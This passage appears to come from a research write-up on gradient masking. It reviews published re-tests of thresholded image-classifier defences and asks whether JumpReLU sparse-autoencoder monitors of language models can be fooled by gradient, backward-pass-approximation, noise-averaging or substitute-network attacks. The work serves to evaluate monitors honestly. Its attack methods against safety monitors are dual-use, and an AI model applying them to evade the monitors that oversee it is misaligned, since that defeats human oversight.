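where the columns of $D$ are feature directions of length one. At the solution, every direction has some remaining correlation with the part of $x$ that the code fails to explain. For an active feature this correlation is exactly $\lambda$ in size. For an inactive one it is at most $\lambda$, and the amount by which it falls short is the feature's distance from switching on.

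When these shortfalls are sorted from smallest to largest, the encoder gap $\tau_s$ is the one in place $s+1$, so all but $s$ of the features are at least that far from becoming active. If five features have shortfalls of 0, 0, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.19, the gap is 0.02 for $s = 2$ and 0.15 for $s = 3$. The tester may choose whichever $s$ gives the best result.

The guarantee is that no change to $x$ of length up to $\nu$ can alter the classifier's label if

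$$\nu \le \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\; \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{C_W}\right\}$$

Here $\rho$ is the margin by which the right label's score exceeds the runner-up's, $C_W$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes, and $\eta_s$ measures how far any $s$ feature directions are from being perpendicular. If we continue the example with $s = 3$, $\rho = 0.3$, $\eta_s = 0.19$ and $C_W = 2$, the gap allows changes up to 0.075 and the margin up to 0.135, so the guaranteed radius is the smaller of the two, 0.075.

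In a synthetic test, PGD attacks inside the guaranteed radius changed no labels, as the theorem requires. On handwritten digits, the guarantee covered about as many images as randomised smoothing, a popular method that must add noise to the classifier to certify it. The shortfall cannot exceed $\lambda$, so the guaranteed radius cannot exceed $\lambda/2$. Raising $\lambda$ allows a larger radius but makes the codes cruder and lowers accuracy.

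The proof doesn't apply to a JumpReLU SAE without changes. In Sulam and colleagues' encoder, an active feature shrinks gradually to zero before turning off, so it is enough to track the inactive features. A JumpReLU feature drops from $\theta$ to zero in one step, so a guarantee would have to cover features on both sides of the threshold.

The feature directions are a problem too. Sulam and colleagues' synthetic dictionary has 120 directions in 100 dimensions, and the largest overlap between two of them is 0.054. The simplest bound on $\eta_s$ is that overlap times $s - 1$, which first exceeds 1 at $s = 20$, where it no longer guarantees anything. Sulam and colleagues use a tighter bound, but an SAE that fits more than a hundred thousand directions into a few thousand dimensions probably has much larger overlaps.

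### From activations to text

All these conditions limit how far the activation moves, but people who want to get past a monitor do it by typing text. Even a one-token edit changes the model's input by an amount the attacker can't scale down, and the change passes through every layer below the monitor. One token can reverse the meaning of a request, which may move the activation a long way, while another one-token edit, such as doubling a space, may hardly move it.

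To turn a bound on activations into a bound on text, a tester would need to know the farthest that any allowed edit can move the activation. Multiplying the most that each layer can stretch its input gives an upper limit on this distance, but for a deep network that limit is usually far too large to be useful. If the edit budget is very small, the tester could try every allowed edit instead. For example, replacing one token in a 20-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 128,000, gives about 2.6 million prompts. But running them all through the model would give the tester the monitor's score for each one, so the bound would no longer be needed.

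Attacking the activation directly can also make a monitor look weaker than it is. Most points within any distance of a given activation don't correspond to any text, so the attack may switch off an alarm feature at a point that no prompt can reach. If an alarm feature has a margin of 0.4, the gradient can be trusted for changes of up to 0.4 in the activation, but the margin doesn't show whether rewording the request changes the activation by 0.04 or by 40.

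## Re-tests of defences that broke the gradient

An attacker can change each pixel of an image by as little as they like, so the gap between activations and text doesn't arise with image classifiers. Researchers have also published many defences for these classifiers with a stated budget and a measured accuracy, which lets others attack the same designs and compare results. In the best-known re-test, from 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined defences that had been accepted that year at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and that their designers claimed were robust against white-box attackers. They excluded two that came with a mathematical proof. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, staying within the budget and attacker's knowledge that the designers had specified.

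### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It can also come from a function that a tester can differentiate without trouble. One of the nine systems flags an image when its distances to its nearest neighbours look unusual. Those distances have a gradient, but as the image moves, other images become its nearest neighbours, and the gradient takes no account of that. (Top-k activations have the same gap.)

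Defences that use randomness when classifying produce stochastic gradients. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image, so a gradient computed for one size and padding could be wrong for the next. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they said that attacking over more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

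Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output into the next run, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the runs. A hundred runs with a slope of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred with a slope of 1.1 give about 14,000. Neither is much use to a gradient-based search. PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones before classifying it, works this way. Its reported accuracy under attack was 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but fell to 9% in the re-test. The partly broken design, Defense-GAN, replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one that a generator network can produce. The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded 45% of the time.

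### Thermometer encoding

Of the nine designs, thermometer encoding most resembles a JumpReLU feature, which has a hard threshold. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, one for each of several evenly spaced thresholds. A bit is 1 if the value is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.62 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value above 0.60 and up to 0.70. The bits change only at the thresholds, so the row's slope is zero everywhere else.

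Ordinary PGD can't work on such a network, so the designers built their own attack, which operates on the discrete codes. They also used it for adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. Buckman and colleagues reported that combining the discrete codes with adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest white-box attack then known from 50.00% to 79.16%.

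One warning sign in their own results was that the white-box attack left accuracy at about 80%, while fooling images built on a different network, with adversarial training but no encoding, lowered it to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the encoding with a better gradient. All accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

| Network | Designers' attack on the codes | Re-test |
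|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | – | 47% |

The encoding alone gave no protection at this budget. This is less surprising given how many bits an attacker could flip. With thresholds 0.1 apart, an attacker who can move a value by 0.031 can flip a bit whenever the value is within that distance of a threshold. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 56% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would be close enough.

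The second row's result is worse than it looks, because adversarial training does better without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had learned to resist the designers' relatively weak attack but was never trained against a stronger one. The masked gradient therefore inflated the measured robustness and also deprived the training of good adversarial examples.

### Replacing the step on the backward pass only

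Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass runs from the input to the loss, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the input, multiplying slopes along the way. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding on the forward pass and used a smooth stand-in for it on the backward pass, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation. For a bit with threshold $t$, the stand-in is

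$$g(x) = \min(\max(x - t,\, 0),\, 1)$$

Rounding $g$ up to the next whole number gives the actual bit. The slope of $g$ is 1 when the pixel value is above the threshold and 0 below it.

The forward pass encodes the earlier pixel value of 0.62 as 1111110000, runs the real classifier on that row and computes the real loss. The backward pass then finds how the loss depends on each bit. If the slopes for the six bits that are on add up to −0.3, the true encoding would multiply each of them by zero, but the stand-in multiplies them by 1, so the pixel's gradient is −0.3 and the attacker lowers the pixel to raise the loss.

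A first step of 0.01 takes the value to 0.61. The row of bits and the loss haven't changed, but the gradient is still −0.3, so the attacker continues. The second step reaches 0.60, the sixth bit switches off, and the next forward pass computes the loss for the new row. Many steps leave the bits unchanged, and each gradient is slightly wrong, so the method often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

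Keeping the real function on the forward pass means that the attacker always measures the loss of the system they want to fool, and computes every gradient at a point that system can actually reach. If the attacker used the stand-in on both passes, the classifier would receive 0.52, 0.42, 0.32, 0.22, 0.12, 0.02 and four zeros instead of six ones and four zeros. It was never trained on such rows, so an image that fools it through them may not fool it through real bits. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the encoding on both passes was many times less effective than replacing it only on the backward pass.

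When a defence returns something close to its input, the stand-in can be even cruder. JPEG compression and reducing the number of colours barely alter an image, so Athalye and colleagues broke both defences by treating them on the backward pass as if they returned the image unchanged.

The stand-in for a thermometer bit has the same slopes that backpropagation gives for JumpReLU, 1 above the threshold and 0 below. An ordinary gradient attack on a JumpReLU feature therefore already resembles the attack that reduced thermometer encoding's accuracy to 0%. This is some reason to think that JumpReLU masks less than a bare step does. But a pixel's ten bits all depend on one number, so when the slope from the bits that are on moves the pixel, the bits that are off change too. Each SAE feature has its own encoder weights, so moving the features that are on may not switch on the ones that are off.

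### A re-test that attacked the wrong system

One of the six complete breaks rested on a mistake. Athalye and colleagues had reported 0% accuracy for stochastic activation pruning, a defence that sets units of a network to zero at random but is more likely to keep the larger activations. Dhillon, who designed the defence, and Carlini, who wrote the copy that the 2018 attack broke, explain the mistake in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). Carlini's copy didn't average its output over many random runs as the original does, so he had to prune far less to keep its accuracy on ordinary images, which made the defence weaker.

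On a correct copy, the old attack produced its chosen wrong label less than half the time, even with more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then built attack images on the same network without pruning and tried them on the pruned one. These succeeded 70% of the time, a sign that pruning was masking the gradient. They concluded that the unpruned network had better gradients, so they kept the pruning on the forward pass and removed it on the backward pass. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

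The 2018 verdict was right, but the published evidence for it was wrong for two years. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because both teams had released their code. They also warn that the backward-pass approximation often does worse than the ordinary gradient unless testers apply it carefully. A failed attack that uses the approximation is therefore no more conclusive than any other failed attack.

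### A detector on thresholded activations

The early design closest to an SAE monitor is *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017), a detector for adversarial images. It compares each ReLU activation from a late layer of an image classifier with one or more thresholds, which turns the layer into a discrete code. A second classifier then compares that code with stored examples. Both steps hinder an attacker who needs a gradient. The thresholds provide no useful gradient, and the similarity score in the second step falls off so fast with distance that its gradient is also almost zero for a code far from every stored example.

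Lu and colleagues counted the detector's gradient obfuscation in its favour, calling it "quite robust", but one of their results gives a reason for doubt. They used SafetyNet to tell real scenes from manipulated ones and attacked the classifier and detector together. Gradient attacks got a real scene labelled as fake without setting off the detector 3.7% of the time, while transfer attacks did so 9.8% of the time. Gradient attacks normally succeed more often than transfer attacks, as they did when passing off a fake as real (16.3% against 7.9%). The two kinds of attack may have changed the inputs by different amounts, so this result is only a hint.

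In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) rebuilt SafetyNet for handwritten digits, trained ordinary networks to imitate its scores, and used those networks to create fooling images. For 98 of 100 digits, the altered image fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. The average change was 3.37 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), about twice the 1.57 that the same method needed against an undefended digit classifier. The thresholds may therefore have somewhat increased the change needed to fool the system, but they didn't prevent the attack. Lu and colleagues hadn't published their code or tested on digits, so the result is stronger evidence against the design than against their particular system.

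Hashemi and colleagues also fooled the adversarially trained thermometer network on all 100 images they tried, with an average L2 change of 2.79. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 gives an L2 change of only 1.72, so their typical fooling image was well outside the budget, and the result is weak evidence about the claim at 0.031.

### Thresholds that do protect

Some steps that break the gradient also make a classifier harder to fool. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, rounded every pixel of handwritten digits to black or white, then attacked the classifier using an approximate gradient for the rounding step. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, rounding raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39%.

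The attack had a usable gradient, so masking can't explain all of that gain. Most pixels in these images are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 can't move them past the midpoint. Chen and colleagues also used this fact to certify robustness for individual images, and those guarantees hold against any future attack.

Photographs have pixel values across the whole range. On CIFAR-10, rounding to eight levels raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack only from 4.20% to 9.12%, at a budget of 2 brightness levels. Retraining on rounded images raised it to 28.13%, compared with the classifier's 92.27% on untouched images. For an adversarially trained classifier at a budget of 8 brightness levels, rounding raised accuracy under attack only from 45.50% to 46.80%.

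The operation and the attack are the same in both cases, but the data lie at different distances from the threshold. That distance also determines whether an attacker can switch a JumpReLU feature on or off.

### Adversarial training as a contrast

Two of the nine defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for their defence, and measured it at 47% with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Gradient attacks fool this network about half the time, which is evidence that its gradients are usable. The other defence had only 15% accuracy at half that budget, close to the 16% that its designers had reported.

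Only the modest claims held up. In early 2018, ranking the CIFAR-10 defences by reported accuracy would have put thermometer encoding, at 80%, far ahead of the network that was actually stronger.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the defences that withstand attacks designed against them. But adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, protects only against the kind of input change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

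### How much the counts prove

One successful attack within the stated budget refutes a claim of robustness. The re-tests therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that several published claims were false, and that a step in the network helped hide this in at least one case.

Defences continued to fail after the problem was known. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen later defences, including k-winners-take-all. The designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with exact knowledge of how a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, using only techniques already in the literature. As in the thermometer result, several of the defences did worse when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training does alone.

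But neither seven out of nine nor thirteen out of thirteen is an estimate of how often a threshold misleads testers. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that reviewers had accepted and that each illustrated a different idea. Many of the thirteen failed for reasons unrelated to thresholds, such as a badly chosen loss. The 2018 group is closer to a complete count, but it covers only one conference's accepted papers in one year, and only a few of those defences contained a hard step.

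Published defences are also a selected sample, because designs that fail under a gradient attack are less likely to be published. Suppose researchers try 100 designs, of which 5 are robust, 10 mask their gradients and 85 fail under a gradient attack. If they publish only the 15 that survive, two-thirds of the published defences mask their gradients, compared with a tenth of all the designs. JumpReLU hasn't been through this selection, because the builders of SAEs chose it for how well it reconstructs activations. The same selection would occur if a developer built several monitors and kept whichever one best withstood a gradient attack.

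### Five warning signs

From these cases Athalye and colleagues drew up five signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

1. An attack with a single step succeeds more often than one with many steps. The longer attack is stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, as with the 67% and 80% for thermometer encoding.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. The designers of Defense-GAN ran such an attack, and it fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time.
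4. Random sampling, with 100,000 tries or more, finds fooling inputs within a budget where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

A thresholded monitor can mislead a tester without showing most of these signs. In the three-feature monitor from the discussion of switching distances, feature A is on, features B and C are off, and switching C on lowers the score by about 3.2. At a budget of 0.2, the gradient attack misses C but still lowers the score twice as much as it does at half that budget, so the fifth sign is absent. One step does as well as many because the score is linear along the attack's path. With no limit on the change, the attack would switch off A, the only feature that raises the score. Random changes of length 0.2 would switch C on about one time in five with three inputs, but practically never with several thousand.

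The last sign to check is the comparison with a black-box attack. Suppose the tester builds the change on a copy of the monitor that uses plain ReLU. C is on in that copy, so it has a gradient and gets the largest share of the movement. When the tester tries the same change on the real monitor, it pushes C over its threshold and lowers the score by about 3.2. This is clear evidence of masking, and the other four signs provide none.

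Some defences pass all five checks even though their apparent strength comes from masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to treating a clean result as proof. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the checks may not cover every case, but other researchers had begun to treat passing them as sufficient. The counterexample is a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations, with the amount learned during adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it passed all five checks.

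Popovic and colleagues trained an image network on 100 classes of photographs, with and without the noise. At a budget of 4/255, the plain network kept 50.94% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, and one noisy version kept 60.60%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network fell to 44.50%, below the plain one. The same reversal occurred in all 16 comparisons with the ten-step attack, across two architectures, two budgets and several ways of adding the noise.

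They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist and warn that even this may not catch everything. Averaged gradients can miss gradient masking with JumpReLU, because they leave out the jump at its threshold.

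## JumpReLU and k-winners-take-all as proposed defences

In 2019, two groups proposed JumpReLU and top-k, activation functions that today's SAEs use, as defences for image classifiers. Their experiments come closest to a direct test of whether these functions mask gradients. Other researchers later re-tested the top-k defence and broke it. Nobody appears to have published a re-test of the JumpReLU defence, so the evidence on it comes from its designers' own results.

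### JumpReLU as a retrofit

In *JumpReLU*, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) sought a defence with almost no overhead. They replaced every ReLU in already trained image classifiers with JumpReLU and left the weights unchanged. The user sets one threshold for the whole network by checking how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary images. They reasoned that an adversarial perturbation is a weak signal, so units that ignore weak signals should block some of it.

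The JumpReLU paper tests the defence on a small network for handwritten digits, with a threshold of 1.0, and on three networks for CIFAR-10: an AlexNet-like network (0.4), a WideResNet (0.07) and a MobileNetV2 (0.06). Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points on all four. The paper also tests JumpReLU on adversarially trained versions of these networks. They were trained on single-gradient-step attacks, the method that led to gradient masking in Inception v3, so even with plain ReLU they may look stronger than they are.

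Erichson and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 for seven steps with a perturbation size of 0.01. Their formula uses 0.01 as the length of each step, which would allow a total change of up to 0.07. Seven steps is a short attack whether 0.01 limits each step or the total change, and they defend the choice by assuming an attacker with limited computing power. The table gives each network's accuracy when PGD attacked it directly, then the retrofitted network's accuracy on attack images built using the plain ReLU network.

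| Network | ReLU, direct | JumpReLU, direct | JumpReLU, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 66.69% | 83.21% | 91.65% |
| AlexNet-like | 6.38% | 18.56% | 45.75% |
| WideResNet | 0.37% | 0.95% | 0.39% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.74% | 0.92% | 0.54% |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained | 60.43% | 67.89% | 70.25% |
| MobileNetV2, adversarially trained | 53.98% | 59.66% | 66.37% |

JumpReLU raises accuracy under direct attack in every row, but by less than one point for the WideResNet and MobileNetV2 without adversarial training. Erichson and colleagues call the results competitive with thermometer encoding, for which Buckman and colleagues had reported 65.67% on a WideResNet. But the 2018 re-test had already shown that thermometer encoding's high scores came from a weak attack.

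### Two attacks that disagree

The most impressive numbers in the JumpReLU experiments come from DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools a classifier. DeepFool treats the classifier as if it were linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Erichson and colleagues also ran a trust-region attack with 1,000 steps, as a less computationally intensive substitute for a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner. Both attacks fooled the networks on practically every image, so the experiments compare networks by how large a change it took to fool them, as a percentage of the size of the image.

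| Network | DeepFool: ReLU | DeepFool: JumpReLU | Trust region: ReLU | Trust region: JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 17.9% | 34.1% | 18.9% | 25.0% |
| AlexNet-like | 1.2% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet | 1.4% | 14.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.7% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained | 6.4% | 44.4% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| MobileNetV2, adversarially trained | 4.7% | 62.6% | 4.1% | 4.9% |

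On the plain networks the two attacks roughly agree. After the retrofit they differ by a factor of between five and thirteen on CIFAR-10. Judging by DeepFool alone, the WideResNet has become ten times as hard to fool. But a fooling image that needs a change of 1.9% exists whether or not DeepFool finds it, so the WideResNet's true average cannot be above 1.9%. (A version of DeepFool that measures change by Euclidean length goes from 1.8% to 18.5%, so the choice of distance doesn't explain the gap.)

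For a tester's purposes, this is gradient masking, because most of the apparent robustness disappears when the attack changes. A likely reason is that DeepFool uses the size of the gradient as well as its direction, and the gradient does not account for the jump at the threshold. Suppose a score is twice the output of one JumpReLU unit with a threshold of 1, and the label changes when the score falls below 0.5. At a pre-activation of 1.2, the score is 2.4 and its slope is 2, so DeepFool calculates that the pre-activation must fall by 0.95. A fall of 0.2 would be enough, because the unit switches off at 1. DeepFool takes the full 0.95 in one step, stops because the label has changed, and reports a distance almost five times too large.

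Trust-region methods generally take shorter steps when their local approximation has been inaccurate, so they are less prone to this kind of overshoot. Erichson and colleagues describe the resilience to DeepFool as "stellar". They recognise that the trust-region attack is stronger, but they don't ask why the gap between the two attacks appeared only after the retrofit.

The overshoot also affects a second claimed benefit of JumpReLU: if attackers need larger changes, a separate detector should spot attacked images more easily. The detector's AUC is the chance, in percent, that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Replacing ReLU with JumpReLU raised the AUC from 73.41 to 78.24 for DeepFool and from 72.47 to 74.71 for the trust-region attack. The gain is smaller for the trust-region attack, which doesn't make unnecessarily large changes.

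The trust-region attack still needed 19% to 46% more change after the retrofit, depending on the network. The retrofit could be protecting the networks by ignoring weak signals, or the attack could be weaker because it uses the same incomplete gradient. An attack that estimates the gradient from the retrofitted networks' outputs would help decide between these explanations, but Erichson and colleagues don't report one.

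### Transfer in one direction

Transferred images lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did on two of the networks in the first table, to 0.39% rather than 0.95% for the WideResNet and to 0.54% rather than 0.92% for MobileNetV2. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a standard warning sign, but these differences are too small to be strong evidence. The two attacks were also probably not identical, since the plain WideResNet scores 0.0% in the transfer experiment and 0.37% in the direct one.

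On the other networks, the direct attack lowered accuracy more than the transferred images did, as is normal. The gap was wide for the AlexNet-like network, which had 18.56% accuracy under the direct attack and 45.75% on images transferred from the plain network. Its own gradient was therefore a much better guide for the attack than the plain network's, even if the jumps distorted it. This network also has a larger threshold than the WideResNet or MobileNetV2, although thresholds in different networks aren't directly comparable.

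Erichson and colleagues then built attack images at one threshold and tested them at others. They used enough PGD steps to fool the network almost every time at the original threshold. On CIFAR-10, images built on the plain ReLU network reduced accuracy to 23.4% at a threshold of 0.4, while images built at 0.4 reduced the plain network's accuracy only to 68.5%. They compared five thresholds on each dataset, and in all ten pairs the images transferred better from the lower threshold to the higher one.

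Masking could explain the one-directional pattern, since a network with smaller jumps has a more complete gradient and might therefore produce better fooling images. But the pattern would appear even if both gradients worked perfectly. An attack on the network with a threshold of 0.4 can succeed by nudging many units just across the threshold, which changes each unit's output by 0.4. In the plain network, the same nudges change each output only by the size of the nudge, so the image no longer fools it.

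One result from this experiment favours the innocent explanation. At a threshold of 0.4, the direct attack reduced accuracy to 0.06%, while the best transferred images reduced it only to 12.4%. Ordinary PGD was therefore not stuck, since with enough steps it fooled the network nearly every time. The 0.06% may not be comparable with the 18.56% from seven steps, because the extra steps also allowed larger perturbations if nothing else limited the total change.

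Erichson and colleagues suggest, as a curiosity, that a defender could exploit the pattern by computing gradients with a large threshold and classifying with a small one, a setup they call somewhat pathological. This would be pure masking, since the same images would still fool the classifier, and an attacker who knew the smaller threshold could compute gradients with it instead.

### Random thresholds

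The 2019 preprint has an appendix, absent from the version published in 2020, on a JumpReLU whose threshold changes at random each time the network runs. The threshold is drawn uniformly from between 60% and 100% of some maximum. Erichson and colleagues write that the idea is to produce obfuscated gradients, and they acknowledge that earlier work had shown that such gradients do not guarantee safety.

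The randomness weakened their attacks. Under PGD, the WideResNet without adversarial training had 13.40% accuracy, up from 0.95% with a fixed threshold. On the adversarially trained WideResNet, the average change needed by the trust-region attack rose from 6.1% to 18.1%, and the attack still failed on 29.27% of images. They conclude that randomness improves robustness, but they don't report averaging over the random thresholds, the step that broke a randomised defence in the 2018 re-test.

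The remark about obfuscation applies only to the random version. The designers present the fixed version, which SAEs use, as a filter for weak signals. Their tables show that it causes one gradient attack to miss many weaknesses, causes PGD to miss far fewer, if any, and may provide a little real protection.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues explicitly aimed to make the network's gradient unusable. High accuracy and robustness seemed to conflict, so they asked whether a network could have adversarial examples that were "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced every ReLU in ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a top-k function that keeps the largest tenth of a layer's outputs. The function ranks outputs across the entire layer, so a unit in one corner of the picture can switch off a unit in the opposite corner.

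Proponents of k-winners-take-all argue that it differs from obfuscation because the gradient is undefined at every input where one unit replaces another among the k winners. An attacker will almost never land exactly on such an input, but the gradient between these inputs is of little practical use because it describes only a tiny region.

For a single layer, the inputs that keep the same winners form a region with flat walls, one for each pairing of a winner with a loser. A layer that keeps 100 of its 1,000 units has 100 × 900, or 90,000, possible walls around each region. (Many of them lie behind others and never form part of the boundary.) Xiao and colleagues prove that the regions become smaller as the layer gets wider. Their theorem concerns a layer with $l$ units, an input of $m$ numbers, random Gaussian weights and no bias. If the layer keeps a share $\gamma$ of its units, and

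$$l \ge C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

for some constant $C$, then with high probability the set of winners changes for every input whose squared sideways distance from the original is at least $\beta$ times the original's squared length. Only sideways distance counts, because multiplying an input by a positive number leaves the ranking of the units unchanged. To halve the distance that guarantees a change of winners, $\beta$ has to fall to a quarter, so the layer must be a little more than four times as wide.

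The theorem covers a single untrained layer. In a deep network, changing which units win in an early layer alters the inputs to all later layers and may change the winners there too.

Training avoids this problem because it changes the weights rather than the input. Xiao and colleagues show that in a wide enough random layer, different training examples have almost no winners in common. A small change in the weights therefore affects the winners for only a few examples, so the loss summed over the whole training set hardly jumps.

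### What the designers measured

Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031. Without adversarial training, accuracy under the strongest white-box attack they tried was 0.0% with ReLU and 13.1% with k-winners-take-all. With adversarial training, it was 43.6% with ReLU and 50.7% with k-winners-take-all (the re-test paper gives the last figure as 50.0%). K-winners-take-all lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about four or five points.

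Replacing ReLU with k-winners-take-all also widened the gap between gradient attacks. DeepFool behaved much as it had on the JumpReLU networks. It left the ordinary ReLU network with 1.5% accuracy and the k-winners-take-all network with 55.6%, while PGD left the latter with 13.3%. The Carlini and Wagner attack also became less effective. On the adversarially trained ReLU network it was slightly stronger than PGD, leaving 43.6% accuracy compared with 46.3%. On the k-winners-take-all version it was weaker, leaving 64.4% compared with PGD's 51.4%.

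Xiao and colleagues used a black-box attack to check for gradient masking. They trained a second copy of each network from a different random start, built adversarial images on one copy and tested them on the other. The adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all kept 67.2% accuracy on the transferred images. The direct attack reduced accuracy further, so the check found no sign of masking.

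Results in the same table suggest that the check was too weak. Fooling images transferred between two ordinary ReLU networks reduced accuracy to 4.8%, but those transferred between two k-winners-take-all networks without adversarial training reduced it only to 71.2%. Images built on the ReLU network lowered the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy further, to 61.2%. A second k-winners-take-all network was evidently a poor source of fooling images, because its own jumps made its gradient just as hard for the attacker to use.

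### The re-test

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence because it deliberately attempted something that earlier work had called a fundamental flaw. They point out that two networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations when trained from different starting points. Transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

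The evaluation began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss rose and fell without a reliable trend, and the attack seemed to find images that fooled the network by chance. A plot of the network's output along a random direction from a clean image showed the output staying nearly constant, flipping to a new level, staying there and flipping again, all within a 0.1% change to the input. A gradient taken on one of these plateaus gives no information about the next.

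To get around this, they averaged the slope over a region large enough to contain many plateaus. At each step they drew 20,000 noisy copies of the image, with noise of standard deviation 8/255, the same size as the perturbation budget, and averaged the resulting slope estimates. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network without adversarial training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

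It isn't entirely clear from the paper what the attack averaged. The printed formula averages gradients, which would leave out the jumps. But the paper describes the plan as a black-box attack that estimates slopes from differences in the output, and later calls it black-box again. The formula also divides by the size of the noise, which fits an estimate from outputs but not an average of gradients. If the attack used outputs, it included the jumps. If it averaged gradients, the slopes on the plateaus must have contained enough information once enough of them were combined. A tester who wants to copy the attack on a JumpReLU monitor would need to know which it used, because only the output-based version is correct there.

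The attack evaluates the network two million times per image, 50,000 times as often as the original 40-step PGD. The result is still decisive because the attack stays within the claimed perturbation budget.

The 0.16% is also far below the 43.6% that Xiao and colleagues measured for adversarial training with plain ReLU. As with thermometer encoding, the defence seems to have undermined the adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that the jumps may create new adversarial examples by making the output vary erratically where an ordinary network would have been confident and right.

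### Attacking without gradients

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences, including k-winners-take-all, against attackers who never see the target's parameters. The stronger kind of attacker labels training images by querying the defended network, trains a small ReLU network on those labels, and attacks that network with gradient methods. The weaker kind trains its network on the original labels and never queries the target. The targets were ResNet-56s without adversarial training.

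On CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all gave no protection against the weaker attacker, whose best method left the undefended network with 38.4% accuracy and the defended one with 38.5%. The defence made the network more vulnerable to the stronger attacker, who could query it and had all the training images. Under that attack, accuracy was 25.9% without the defence and 13.5% with it.

Mahmood and colleagues attribute the worse result to lower accuracy on clean images, which they trace to the different software used for the two networks. Lower clean accuracy may explain part of the result, but that gap was only 5.3 points, less than half the gap under attack. The attack's success also depended heavily on access to training data, and the defended network kept 77.5% accuracy when the querying attacker had only 1% of the images.

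Xiao and colleagues considered an attacker who uses a smooth stand-in for the top-k function on the backward pass, as with thermometer encoding. They argued that every layer would need a stand-in, and that the errors would build up from layer to layer until the gradient was useless. The imitation network avoids this problem because it approximates the whole classifier at once. It is an ordinary ReLU network with a usable gradient, and many images that fool it also fool the original.

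More generally, Mahmood and colleagues see no reason to expect security from a new activation function that leaves a network's behaviour on clean images almost unchanged, unless it fundamentally changes how the network processes an image. This is a good starting assumption for SAE monitors too. If a probe on JumpReLU features agrees with a probe on the raw pre-activations for nearly every ordinary prompt, the two probably respond to much the same things in the activation.

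### One layer of jumps

A monitor built on an SAE has far fewer places where the gradient can fail than a k-winners-take-all network does. The language model that computes the activation is usually smooth or nearly so, the SAE's encoder adds one layer of jumps, and the probe after it is often a weighted sum. When a feature switches on or off, the score changes by the feature's output times its readout weight, and no later layer amplifies the change.

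The number of jumps is also easy to bound with JumpReLU. Each pre-activation is a linear function of the activation, so it crosses its threshold at most once along any straight line through activation space. A monitor that reads twenty features therefore has at most twenty jumps along the whole line. By contrast, the k-winners-take-all network had several jumps within a thousandth of the input's range.

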